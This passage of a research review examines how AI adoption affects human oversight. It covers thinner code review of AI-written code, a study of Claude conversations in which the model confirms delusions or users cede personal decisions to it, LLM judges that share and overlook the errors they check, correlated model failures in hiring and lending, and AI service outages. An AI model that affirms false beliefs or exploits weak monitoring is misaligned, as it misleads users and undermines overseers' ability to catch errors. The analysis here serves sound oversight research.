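Merges and reversals may have stayed stable because the AI-written code was as good as the human code it replaced. It may also be that human review had never caught many faults, so less of it made little difference, or that the faults take longer to appear. He and colleagues note that the merge rate is a weak measure of quality once review becomes lenient or automated, because the test for merging has changed. Reversals are more informative, but they miss defects and maintenance problems that emerge later. The researchers conclude only that there was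 no sudden drop in quality.

Reviewers don't seem to have been more lenient with AI-written code than with other code. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-authored were no less likely to get a human review. They drew about 9% more human comments after the technology chief set the target, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. Review became thinner across all of the company's code because there was too much for the reviewers to read.

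These records don't prove that people lost influence over the product. Managers chose the target, paid for the tools and let automated review take over part of the work, and they could presumably reverse those decisions. Developers can still ask for a different feature. But the records show that people are now less likely to see for themselves whether they got what they asked for. Planting known faults in a sample of changes, as one might with a board that approves AI recommendations, would show how many the remaining reviews catch.

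He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of code review as well as for output, and track which code people no longer read. Coverage alone would be a weak target because reviewers can meet it by approving changes without reading them. The company's many new code repositories and strong push to adopt AI made it a favourable case, so the same pattern may not appear elsewhere.

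### People who hand over their judgement

Conversation logs show what people ask AI systems to do. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reports that 77% of companies' use of Claude through its programming interface involved automation, often with companies delegating the whole task. In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic classed just over half of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer chatbot, as "augmentation", meaning that the person and Claude worked on the task together.

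The distinction between delegating to an AI and collaborating with it is a poor guide to who exercises judgement. Someone who has Claude convert 500 invoices to another format delegates the whole task but gives up very little judgement. Someone who spends an hour discussing with Claude whether to leave their spouse is collaborating, but may end up letting Claude decide.

*Who's in Charge?* looks for this second kind of case. Its researchers, two of them at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts rarely reveal what someone truly values, so the study mainly measures the *potential* for each of these. Severe cases include Claude confirming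 a delusion, a user relying on Claude to judge right and wrong, and a user leaving many personal decisions to it.

Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of all conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe cases in the other two categories were rarer. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would still be 76,000 conversations.

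The rates vary by topic. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use. The overall rate would therefore fall if programmers used Claude more, even if nobody else changed their behaviour. Anyone tracking influence over time should report each topic separately.

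The study also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user regretting having sent a message Claude wrote. It found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because the study could count only what people revealed in the same conversation, and people who still believe a delusion won't express regret about it.

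The model's grading is less certain than a figure like 0.076% suggests. Over 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A grader that always answered "mild" would pass it for every conversation that wasn't severe. Among 539 conversations that the model flagged because users seemed to treat Claude as an authority, the second most common pattern was users making Claude call *them* "Master" or act as their servant, which is the reverse. Small error rates also matter a lot when severe cases are so rare. If the model wrongly graded one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, which is most of the 0.076%.

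In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't know why, but one possible reason is a change in who leaves ratings. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This is consistent with Oberman's assumption that people who rely more on an adviser rate it more highly, although the study measured potential for harm rather than reliance.

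Even a perfect version of this study would measure something narrower than human influence over an ecosystem. It covers only one company's chatbot, one conversation at a time. It doesn't count the loss of a skill unless people need that skill to understand their situation or act on their values. It might miss an official who has Claude write a policy paper and signs it unread, because the conversation would look like ordinary office work.

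### Trends without a known starting level

A fall in any of these indicators is hard to interpret because people's influence was already imperfect and unequal before AI, and nobody measured it well. When a bank automates its lending, loan officers lose discretion, but applicants never had any, and some officers may have used theirs unfairly. If we don't know how much influence each group had to begin with, we can't tell how much has been lost or whether the loss is bad.

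I agree with the usual reply that one can track a trend without knowing the starting level, but only if the measure keeps the same meaning over time. Marks on a post show that a lake is falling even if nobody knows its depth, provided the post doesn't move. The merge rate at He and colleagues' company changed meaning once software did most of the reviewing. The rise in *Who's in Charge?* may partly reflect a change in who rates conversations. Anthropic's index will be comparable from year to year only if the company keeps the same definitions and checks new grading models against old ones.

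He and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by comparing each developer's output with the same developer's output before adopting AI, and with that of coworkers whose AI use didn't change in the same months. This method requires records from before adoption and some people who haven't adopted AI yet. Of the 564 developers in their main analysis, 113 never adopted it. Such comparison groups will shrink as AI spreads, so institutions that want a baseline should record who reviews and overrides what before they automate.

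Trends also need to be broken down by group, because one group can gain while another loses. At the company, adopting AI raised output by about 86% among managers and about 27% among individual contributors, the most junior engineering tier in the study. Managers who had written little code could now contribute more. Neither a company-wide average nor the share of code written by AI would show that change.

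## Experiments on whether AI systems make the same mistakes

Usage records show how much people rely on AI systems, but not whether those systems would fail the same person or fail on the same day. To find out, researchers give many systems the same questions and compare their mistakes. This takes fairly little work because public leaderboards already hold hundreds of models' answers to the same benchmark questions.

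### Counting suppliers and counting behaviours

An ecosystem can be diverse in its suppliers, in how its systems behave, or both. The usual measure for suppliers is the *Herfindahl index*, which competition authorities use to judge how concentrated a market is. It is the sum of the squared market shares. If three AI companies hold 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Dividing 1 by the index gives the *effective number* of suppliers, which is the number of equal-sized companies that would give the same index. In this case it is about 2.6.

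The index only needs sales figures, but it says nothing about how the products behave. A measure of behaviour starts from the *error correlation* between two systems, written r. It is 1 if they err on exactly the same cases and 0 if they overlap only as often as their error rates predict. For N systems with an average correlation of r, the effective number is:

*N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)*

Ten systems with r = 0.1 count as about 5.3 independent ones, and ten with r = 0.68 count as about 1.4. With r = 0.68, even a million systems would count as less than 1.5. These figures come from a survey-sampling formula that assumes all the systems are equally accurate and equally correlated. It applies to averaging the systems' judgements, which partly cancels out independent errors but not shared ones.

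Both effective numbers are special cases of 1 / (H + r × (1 − H)), where H is the Herfindahl index and r is the correlation between the models' errors. The three companies above count as 2.6 companies if their models err independently, but as only 1.6 if r is 0.4.

However, an effective number based on pairs doesn't measure how many people every system fails. In the first example, each of the three lenders has a 20% error rate. Even if no two lenders' errors are correlated, all three could refuse between 0% and 4% of creditworthy applicants. Under full independence, the expected figure would be 0.8%. Someone who worries about applicants whom every lender refuses should therefore count them directly.

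### Wrong answers in common

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment so far. The team took the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

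Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. On HELM, where each question has three wrong answers, models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time, but the actual models matched 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, models matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected by chance. One pair on HELM, a Google model and one from Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two, and a Herfindahl index would count them as separate suppliers.

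Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies. In the HELM regression, sharing a company adds about 2 percentage points to the rate at which two models match. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate rises by about 13 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard the effects are closer, at about 7 points for sharing a company and 5 for higher accuracy. So buying from a different company may add little diversity if every buyer picks one of the most accurate models.

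The random baseline probably makes these figures look more alarming than they should. It assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely, but a good exam question often has one wrong answer that is especially tempting. If 70% of wrong responses choose that answer and the rest are split evenly between the other two wrong options, two unrelated models that both get the question wrong will give the same answer 53.5% of the time, which isn't far below 60%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, and that available metrics don't account for this.

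A more elaborate metric comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They call it CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

*(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)*

CAPA is 0 if two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 if they always agree with full confidence. An older metric, *error consistency*, has the same form but counts any two wrong answers as agreement, whereas CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement. CAPA also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so two models split 49 to 51 and 51 to 49 count as similar although their top answers differ.

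Suppose two models each give the right answer an average probability of 70% on questions with four options. The expected chance that both pick the right answer is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The expected chance that both pick the same wrong answer is 0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.03, so the expected agreement is 0.52. If the observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.25.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, in line with what Kim and colleagues found. Both teams used multiple-choice questions, and companies have since replaced most of the models they tested. It is hard to tell from these data whether the trend continued, and a saturated benchmark can't answer the question because the best models now make too few mistakes on it.

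### AI judges that share the errors they look for

Shared errors matter for collective error correction as well as for diversity, because developers increasingly use one model to check another. If both models make the same mistake, the one doing the checking will mark it as correct.

For example, suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, its judge gets 80 right, and both are wrong on 15. Because of its other 5 errors, the judge rejects 5 of the model's correct answers. If the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of the 15 questions, the judge also accepts 9 wrong answers, so the model scores 74 instead of its true 70. With the one-third match rate expected by chance, the judge would accept 5 wrong answers and the score would be 70.

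Kim and colleagues found this inflation on real leaderboard answers. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, and underrated more accurate models, sometimes marking their correct answers wrong. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on 39 models and found that every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. Controlling for accuracy weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct. But on the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

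These results suggest that the usual precaution of not letting a model judge itself isn't enough, and that someone who relies on an AI judge should first check its marks against known answers. They also give a practical reason to keep dissimilar models available. Goel and colleagues found that when a weaker model labels training data for a stronger one, the stronger model tends to improve more if the two make different mistakes.

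### Ten copies in a prediction market

In a *prediction market*, participants bet on the answer to a question, and the price is their collective estimate. The market works well when participants' errors are independent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) set up such markets with ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The copies took turns betting on two-answer questions from a benchmark of common misconceptions.

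The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten agents counted as about 1.4 independent ones. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for an agent working alone. The margin of error is too wide to conclude that the market was worse, but it clearly wasn't much better. Markets with 5, 20 and 40 agents did about equally well, and their effective number of independent agents stayed between 1.4 and 1.5.

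Begin and colleagues also had four small models from different families answer separately. The average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. This difference raises the effective number of independent agents in a group of ten from 1.4 to 2.2. Giving ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without a measurable loss of accuracy. More random sampling also lowered the correlation, but the amount needed for a large reduction made the answers worse.

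The study compared Tulu 3, an openly published model, before and after *preference optimization*, a stage of training in which a model learns to favour the kinds of answers that raters prefer. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. The smaller version's accuracy improved by only about two percentage points, which can't easily explain its rise in correlation.

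But these comparisons are between copies of the same model. If a model gives the same answer every time, its copies' answers will be perfectly correlated, so the result may mostly mean that preference training makes a model more consistent with itself. Testing whether it also makes different companies' models more alike would require comparing those models before and after the training.

### What independence should look like

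Begin and colleagues observe that their agents fail together on hard questions and succeed together on easy ones. The main challenge to this whole line of research rests on the same observation. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that researchers can call systems too similar only relative to a *null model*, an assumption about how independent systems would behave, and that they have to choose this assumption themselves.

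The simplest null model gives each system a fixed chance of being right on every question. Suppose instead that half the questions are easy, with a 95% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 45% chance. Two unrelated systems would each be right 70% of the time. The null model predicts that both would be wrong on 9% of questions, but they would both be wrong on about 15%, because their mistakes cluster on the hard half. Their error correlation would be 0.30, and ten such systems would count as 2.7 independent ones, even though they share only the questions.

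Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the null model using *item response theory*, which test designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. Here, the chance of a correct answer depends on the AI model's ability, the question's difficulty, and how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When they reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, accounting for difficulty shrank the correlations considerably, and on HELM some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

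Goel and colleagues considered whether question difficulty explains why more capable models are more alike. They concluded that it was not an important factor, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. But differences in difficulty could still raise the measured similarity of all models, whatever their capability.

A null model can also explain too much, so Jo and colleagues don't conclude from this that the shared errors were an illusion. They prove that for *any* pattern of shared errors, some null model makes the systems look independent. One such model sorts the questions into types according to exactly which systems get them wrong. Each system's results are then the same for every question within a type, so all the agreement becomes a property of the questions. When the researchers gave their own null model more dimensions of ability, the leftover correlations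 on both leaderboards did move towards zero.

Researchers can also miss correlation if the models they compare are too similar, because they have to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only the OpenAI models on HELM, they found almost no excess correlation, because a question that all of them got wrong looked hard. The correlation between the OpenAI models appeared as the researchers added models from other companies, some of which got those questions right. The same happened with 40 *random forests*, an older type of prediction model, that they had trained to predict people's incomes. The random forests looked independent until the researchers added other types of model to the comparison.

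The ten copies of Llama are an extreme case. When copies of one model answer separately, their errors are correlated only because some questions are harder *for that model*. A null model that estimated difficulty from the copies alone would therefore attribute all of the correlation to difficulty and classify the copies as ten independent systems, even though they are not a diverse ecosystem.

Jo and colleagues recommend that evaluators choose varied models and questions, and use theory to decide what the null model should account for. They should then repeat the analysis with several reasonable null models. If the results differ, they should look for the reason instead of reporting whichever result they prefer.

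Following their own advice, the researchers fitted a null model with two dimensions of ability to each leaderboard. On HELM, the second dimension added almost nothing. That could mean that the models are independent apart from difficulty, or that they are all too alike for the data to reveal any dependence, and the researchers say they can't tell which. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which has a wider range of contributors, the models formed two distinct clusters. Neither overall accuracy nor skill in particular subjects explained the clusters, but they matched the models' developers and families fairly well. Jo and colleagues conclude that there is some monoculture on that leaderboard, which is a weaker claim than the 42% match rate seems to support but harder to dismiss.

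The right null model also depends on how the answer will be used. A lender deciding whether a second model would catch the first one's mistakes needs to know if the errors come from the models or from the cases. If the cases are hard for every model, a second model won't help much. The reason every lender said no makes no difference to the applicant. A regulator could therefore publish the share of people whom every system fails, which needs no null model, and use correlations to work out what would reduce it.

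### Applicants whom every system rejects

Kim and colleagues used their résumé ratings to estimate how many applicants would get no interviews. They simulated up to 20 firms hiring for the same job description, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms picked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none.

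The gap between 0.3% and 20% does not by itself show harm from correlated errors, because 20 recruiters who made no mistakes would all choose the same best quarter of applicants and exclude the other 75%. Kim and colleagues recognise that some exclusion may be acceptable if some applicants really are a poor fit. The exclusion rate measures failure only if we also know who should have got an interview, which is why the lenders' example counts only creditworthy applicants.

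In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) reached a milder conclusion. They tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt for each task. The models were similar, but they rarely all excluded the same person. Even a single model's predictions changed somewhat with the wording of the prompt. The difference in results may partly come from the tasks, since each firm in the résumé simulation has to reject three-quarters of applicants. An exclusion rate from one study therefore can't simply be used as a benchmark for another.

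*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* provides the best evidence from real decisions. It covers 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used one vendor, pymetrics, whose models score people on how they play a set of online games. The models recommended against 41.8% of applications on average, and the researchers count this as a rejection because employers with thousands of applicants rarely look further. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten. If the decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate, about one in 6,000 would have been.

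Most of those decisions came from different models, so the correlation must have another source, likely the input. Twelve of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics reuses a person's results for 330 days, so playing badly once may affect every application that person makes in that time. A measure of diversity that only compared the models would miss this source of correlation.

Independence may again be the wrong baseline, because some people are weaker candidates for most jobs. In response, the researchers looked at an earlier study of 83,000 applications sent to large American companies, and found that the number of applicants with no success was close to what independent decisions would predict. However, studies of that type use invented applications with broadly similar qualifications, so they probably include fewer weak candidates than a real pool. The researchers also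 calculated that if each person had applied for every position, at least one model would have recommended them. With so many models, though, even a weak candidate might pass one of them by luck.

Their most useful figure for applicants may be the number of applications needed to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. That number was 25, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. This is easier to interpret than a correlation, and a regulator could turn it into a threshold. But calculating it requires records that link each applicant's results across employers, and the researchers could get these only because one vendor served all the employers.

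### Whether more diversity is better

All this matters only if diversity does some good. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) makes the classic argument that it does. It shows that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than what each firm would otherwise use. This can happen without the algorithm breaking down or facing unusual conditions.

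Suppose two firms hire one person each, in random order, from three candidates, one of whom is excellent. Each firm has its own recruiter, who recognises the excellent candidate half the time and otherwise ranks that person last. If both firms use their recruiters, there is a 75% chance that one of them hires the excellent candidate, because the second recruiter may recognise the candidate if the first does not. If both firms instead use the same algorithm, which recognises the excellent candidate 70% of the time, the chance falls to 70%, because the algorithm makes the same mistake for both firms.

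Both firms will nevertheless buy the algorithm. If the other firm uses a recruiter, switching to the algorithm raises a firm's chance of getting the excellent candidate from 37.5% to 52.5%. If the other firm already uses the algorithm, switching raises it from 32.5% to 35%. Each firm makes a sensible choice, but both end up with a 35% chance instead of the 37.5% they had when both used recruiters. Together, the firms would do best if one used the algorithm and the other kept its recruiter, because one of them would then get the excellent candidate 85% of the time.

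Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove a limit on this loss. In a more general version of the model, firms acting in their own interest still achieve at least half of the best possible total. In the example, they achieve 70 out of 85, or 82%. The proof rules out a complete collapse, but losing up to half of the best possible total would still be serious.

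Applicants can gain from monoculture when the number of jobs is fixed. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg argued in 2024 that if all firms like the same people, those people get several offers and can choose the job they want most. With more varied algorithms, the same number of people find work, but those who do have fewer offers to choose from. Kim and colleagues tested this in a simulated market of 60 applicants and 30 firms with one vacancy each. Successful applicants got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model. People who could send only a few applications also did relatively better. With a shared model, sending 30 applications instead of one made someone about twice as likely to find a job, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random.

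The firms were most likely to hire the best-rated applicants when each used a recent model from one of several companies. These models were more correlated than randomly chosen ones, but they were also more accurate, which apparently mattered more. Among the markets that used AI, firms did worst when they all shared a single randomly chosen model. The researchers produced the ratings themselves and covered only 30 résumés, so this was a small test.

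Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture excludes more people from a fixed number of jobs, but they accept two other arguments for diversity. Several different algorithms together contain more information than any one of them, and a single algorithm tends to favour familiar types of candidate, so firms never learn how unfamiliar ones would have done. However, they point out that someone could combine the different algorithms into one for every firm to use. If this is feasible, which they aren't sure about, it would perform at least as well. In consumer lending, anyone the combined algorithm wrongly refused would still have no other lender to turn to.

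Copies of one system can also get in each other's way when everyone would do better by choosing differently, as when two delivery companies each pick one of two narrow roads. Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues argue in *The Symmetry Trap* that identical models which learn by the same method tend to stay identical, and that this can force them into an outcome worse for all of them. If both companies' systems learn to pick a road at random, they will choose the same one half the time.

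Diversity among models can also harm people. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,500 models trained on medical images such as X-rays and CT scans. Models that were equally accurate overall gave conflicting predictions for the same patient, so a diagnosis could depend on which model the hospital used. Larger, more accurate models disagreed less, which would count as a loss of diversity but is presumably good for patients. Varied models help a patient only if someone asks for a second opinion, and a person in an emergency room usually can't try another hospital the way a borrower can apply to another bank.

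### When all the models learn from the same data

A regulator that wanted lenders' models to fail on different people might not be able to make them do so. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines whether one dataset is enough to train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person, and finds that the answer depends on where the errors come from.

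Some errors come from randomness in training. Retraining on the same data with a different random seed may then produce a model that avoids the error, and the chance that every model makes it can fall quickly as more models are trained. Cohen and colleagues prove this for stable methods, meaning those that make nearly the same predictions whichever sample they learn from when the seed is fixed.

Other errors come from gaps in the data, and retraining can't fix those. Suppose one in every 1,000 applicants belongs to a group that repays its loans but looks unusual on paper. A shared training set of 1,000 past cases has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group. If so, none of the models can learn that these people repay, and all of them may refuse the whole group, however many models there are. Reducing the chance of such a gap to 1% takes about 4,600 cases. Cohen and colleagues prove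 that in the worst case no training method can avoid this need for more data.

If the three lenders trained their models on separate data, the models would fail independently, and the chance that all of them wrongly refuse an applicant would return to one in 125. In theory, even splitting a fixed amount of data can help. The chance that two models trained on separate halves both fail can be lower than the chance that a single model trained on everything fails, at least in the simplified setting where some rule the models could learn is always correct. But each lender's model would then be somewhat less accurate than it could have been, and the example of the two hiring firms shows why a lender would be unlikely to accept that voluntarily.

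## Outages and shared failures in deployed systems

If the three lenders ran their models on one cloud provider and it went down, all three would stop making decisions, even if they had trained the models on separate data. Reliability engineers call this a *common-cause failure*: several systems fail together because of something they share. Keeping a spare, the usual protection against failure, helps less when the spare can fail for the same reason.

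### One shared cause in ten

The simplest measure of common-cause failure is the *beta factor*, or β. It is the share of a system's failures that come from a cause that takes down every system in the group. If n systems each fail a fraction p of the time, the chance that all of them are down is roughly:

*β × p + ((1 − β) × p)ⁿ*

Suppose three AI systems each fail 1% of the time. If they fail independently, all three are down together in one case in a million. If a tenth of each system's failures come from a shared cause that takes down all three, they are down together in about one case in a thousand. Adding a fourth system with the same failure rate and the same shared cause would cut the first figure to one in 100 million but leave the second almost unchanged. Halving the fraction of failures that come from the shared cause would halve the second figure.

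The correlation between any two of these systems' failures is only about 0.1, so by the effective-number formula from the benchmark research, the three are equivalent to about 2.5 independent systems. But all three fail together a thousand times as often as independent systems would, so the formula is a poor guide to how often systems all fail together.

Engineers rarely see enough joint failures to calculate β directly. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) describes a scoring method for digital controls in nuclear plants. Assessors grade a design on eight sub-factors and divide the total points by 51,000. The resulting β ranges from 0.001 with the best grades throughout to 0.3 with the worst, so it depends heavily on the assessors' judgement.

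AI systems may fall well outside this range. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tested two agents running on the same model, which failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. They failed together on 36.3%, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. About 92% of the first agent's failures coincided with the second's. That share isn't an estimate of β, because some missions are hard for any model, and failures also overlapped strongly when the agents used models from different vendors.

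The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause makes every system fail. The *alpha-factor model* drops this assumption and uses the fractions of failures that involve exactly one system, exactly two, and so on. It needs more data, though. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers generally know a lot about how often a component fails but very little about these fractions.

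### How much stops, and for how long

A *recovery curve* plots how much of a service still works at each moment after a failure. If Q(t) is the share of normal function at time t, the total loss is the area between the curve and normal service:

*Loss = ∫ (1 − Q(t)) dt, from the start of the failure until full recovery*

A service that stops completely for two hours and one that runs at 80% for ten hours both lose the equivalent of two hours of normal function. An ambulance dispatcher would much prefer the second, so the lowest level of service matters as well as the total loss.

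Outage durations can mislead without a recovery curve. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT Down For Thousands As Outage Also Hits Claude And Grok* reports that the tracking service IsDown logged 192 ChatGPT incidents between October 2025 and early September 2026, and that OpenAI outages took 456 minutes on average to resolve. Multiplying the two gives 61 days, or about 18% of the period, but ChatGPT was not out of service for that long. Many incidents affect only one feature or a small group of users, which would appear as a shallow dip on the curve.

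*Substitution time* is how long a user needs to get acceptable service some other way, such as from another provider or from staff working by hand. The user's interruption lasts for the provider's recovery time or the substitution time, whichever is shorter. In a four-hour outage, a lender that can switch in 30 minutes loses 30 minutes of service, while one that needs two days to switch loses all four hours.

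Substitution time also depends on who else is switching. Suppose three providers hold 50%, 30% and 20% of a market. If the smallest fails and its customers move to the other two, those two have to handle a quarter more work than usual. If the largest fails, the remaining two have to handle twice their usual work. A plan that works for one lender may therefore fail when every lender follows it. Lagos and Ávila (2026) make the general point in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* that two states with the same number of failed components can differ sharply in how long the rest will last.

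Finance has measures for this kind of spillover. An institution's *value at risk* is the loss it stays below in, say, 95% of periods. *CoVaR*, which the economists Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier developed, is the value at risk of the whole financial system when a particular institution is in distress. The institution's contribution is the difference from normal times:

*ΔCoVaR = CoVaR of the system when A is in distress − CoVaR of the system when A is in its normal state*

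For an AI ecosystem, one could measure losses as the share of hospital work that stops, instead of in money. If that share stays below 2% on 95% of provider A's normal days, and below 30% on 95% of its bad days, ΔCoVaR is 28 percentage points. A cloud provider that serves both A and its rivals could have caused all of the extra disruption, so this difference doesn't prove that A caused it. CoVaR also doesn't measure how bad the remaining 5% of days are. Another measure, *expected shortfall*, does this by averaging the losses on those days. Both measures need a lot of data, because with 20 bad days on record, the worst 5% is a single day.

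### What large outages have shown

Large outages are useful natural experiments because they remove one component from many organisations at once, usually for reasons unrelated to how well each organisation is run.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many crashed machines couldn't download the correction, so staff had to repair them one by one. Microsoft estimated that the update hit 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Market share would have understated the risk, because many of those machines belonged to organisations that many people depend on. Recovery times also varied widely. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main American rivals recovered much sooner.

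On 20 October 2025, two automated processes at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, interfered with each other and left a blank address record for a database service in Northern Virginia, so programs could no longer find it. AWS restored the record in under three hours, but its system for starting new servers depended on the database and had built up a backlog, and full recovery took about 15 hours. The outage disrupted apps around the world, including the AI search engine Perplexity.

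Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for about a fifth of all websites, failed on 18 November 2025. According to the company, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that it uses to detect bots. The file exceeded a built-in limit, which crashed the software that routes traffic. Many people couldn't reach ChatGPT or Claude, although competing companies make them. Counting AI suppliers would not have revealed this shared dependency. Downdetector, a website that collects users' reports and is commonly used to measure outages, also had trouble during the failure.

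ChatGPT had several outages in late 2026. On 25 November, users on all subscription plans saw more errors than usual. The timeline in IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) shows that OpenAI moved from fixing the problem to monitoring it after about an hour and a half, but service looked normal only after 4 hours and 24 minutes. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT Down?* reports that problems with logins and other features on 11 November lasted about 10 hours.

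| Outage | Time until the main fix | Time until normal service |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 78 minutes | 6 days for 97% of machines |
| AWS, October 2025 | Under 3 hours | About 15 hours |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | About 3 hours | Just under 6 hours |
| OpenAI, 25 November 2026 | About 1.5 hours | 4 hours 24 minutes |

In all four cases, full recovery took much longer than the main fix, so a provider that reports only its time to fix understates how long the interruption lasted.

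*OpenAI's 3.5-Hour Outage Failed 75% of ChatGPT Requests* (Faisal, 2026) describes another OpenAI outage and reports that maintenance on 21 November knocked out both copies of a database that OpenAI's login system reads from. If the account is right, this was a clear common-cause failure, because the same maintenance job disabled both copies. However, the account comes from a small news site and gives the outage's length as 211 minutes, although its start and end times are 213 minutes apart, so the details need confirmation from OpenAI.

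It can also be hard to tell whether a failure was shared. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had problems at about the same time. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT down, millions locked out from the AI chatbot* (Chowdhury, 2026) adds Gemini to the list. IBTimes Australia notes that the companies behind the first three run largely separate infrastructure, and it gives no established cause. The timing could be explained by a common supplier, users moving from one service to the next, or chance. If ChatGPT has some incident under way 18% of the time, about 18% of disruptions at a rival will coincide with one by chance. Joint outages therefore need a null model, just as shared errors do. Several *large* outages at once would be less likely, but judging how much less requires records of severity.

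User reports can't establish which service failed, because they often name the wrong one. IBTimes Australia's *Is ChatGPT Down?* describes a fault on 1 December 2026 in the dashboards where business customers track their use of OpenAI's models. The models kept working, but more than 80% of the problem reports on Downdetector at the time were about ChatGPT.

### People whom every service fails

Users know that something is wrong during an outage, but a person may not notice when every available system gives them a wrong answer, and the providers' status pages will still show normal service.

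*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If all three lenders refuse the same 4% of creditworthy applicants, and independent failures would produce 0.8%, the ratio is 5. Software engineers use a similar ratio for pairs of programs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that engineers have long known that separately written programs tend to fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them.

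Bommasani and colleagues tested whether models that share components also share failures. They used German loan records and American census data to train models that predict different facts about the same person, such as whether someone has a job and whether they have health insurance. They then divided the rate at which all the models failed the same person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. This ratio was generally higher for models trained on the same records than for models trained on separate records from the same source, although their error rates were nearly identical. In the census data, the ratio for racial groups stayed close to 1, so an audit that compared only groups would have missed most of the effect.

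Sharing a *foundation model*, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had less predictable effects. The researchers expected models built on the same foundation model to share more failures than models trained from scratch, but on photographs of faces they shared fewer. The researchers suspect that the models trained from scratch had learned the quirks of one small dataset. A list of shared components is therefore only a rough proxy for shared failures.

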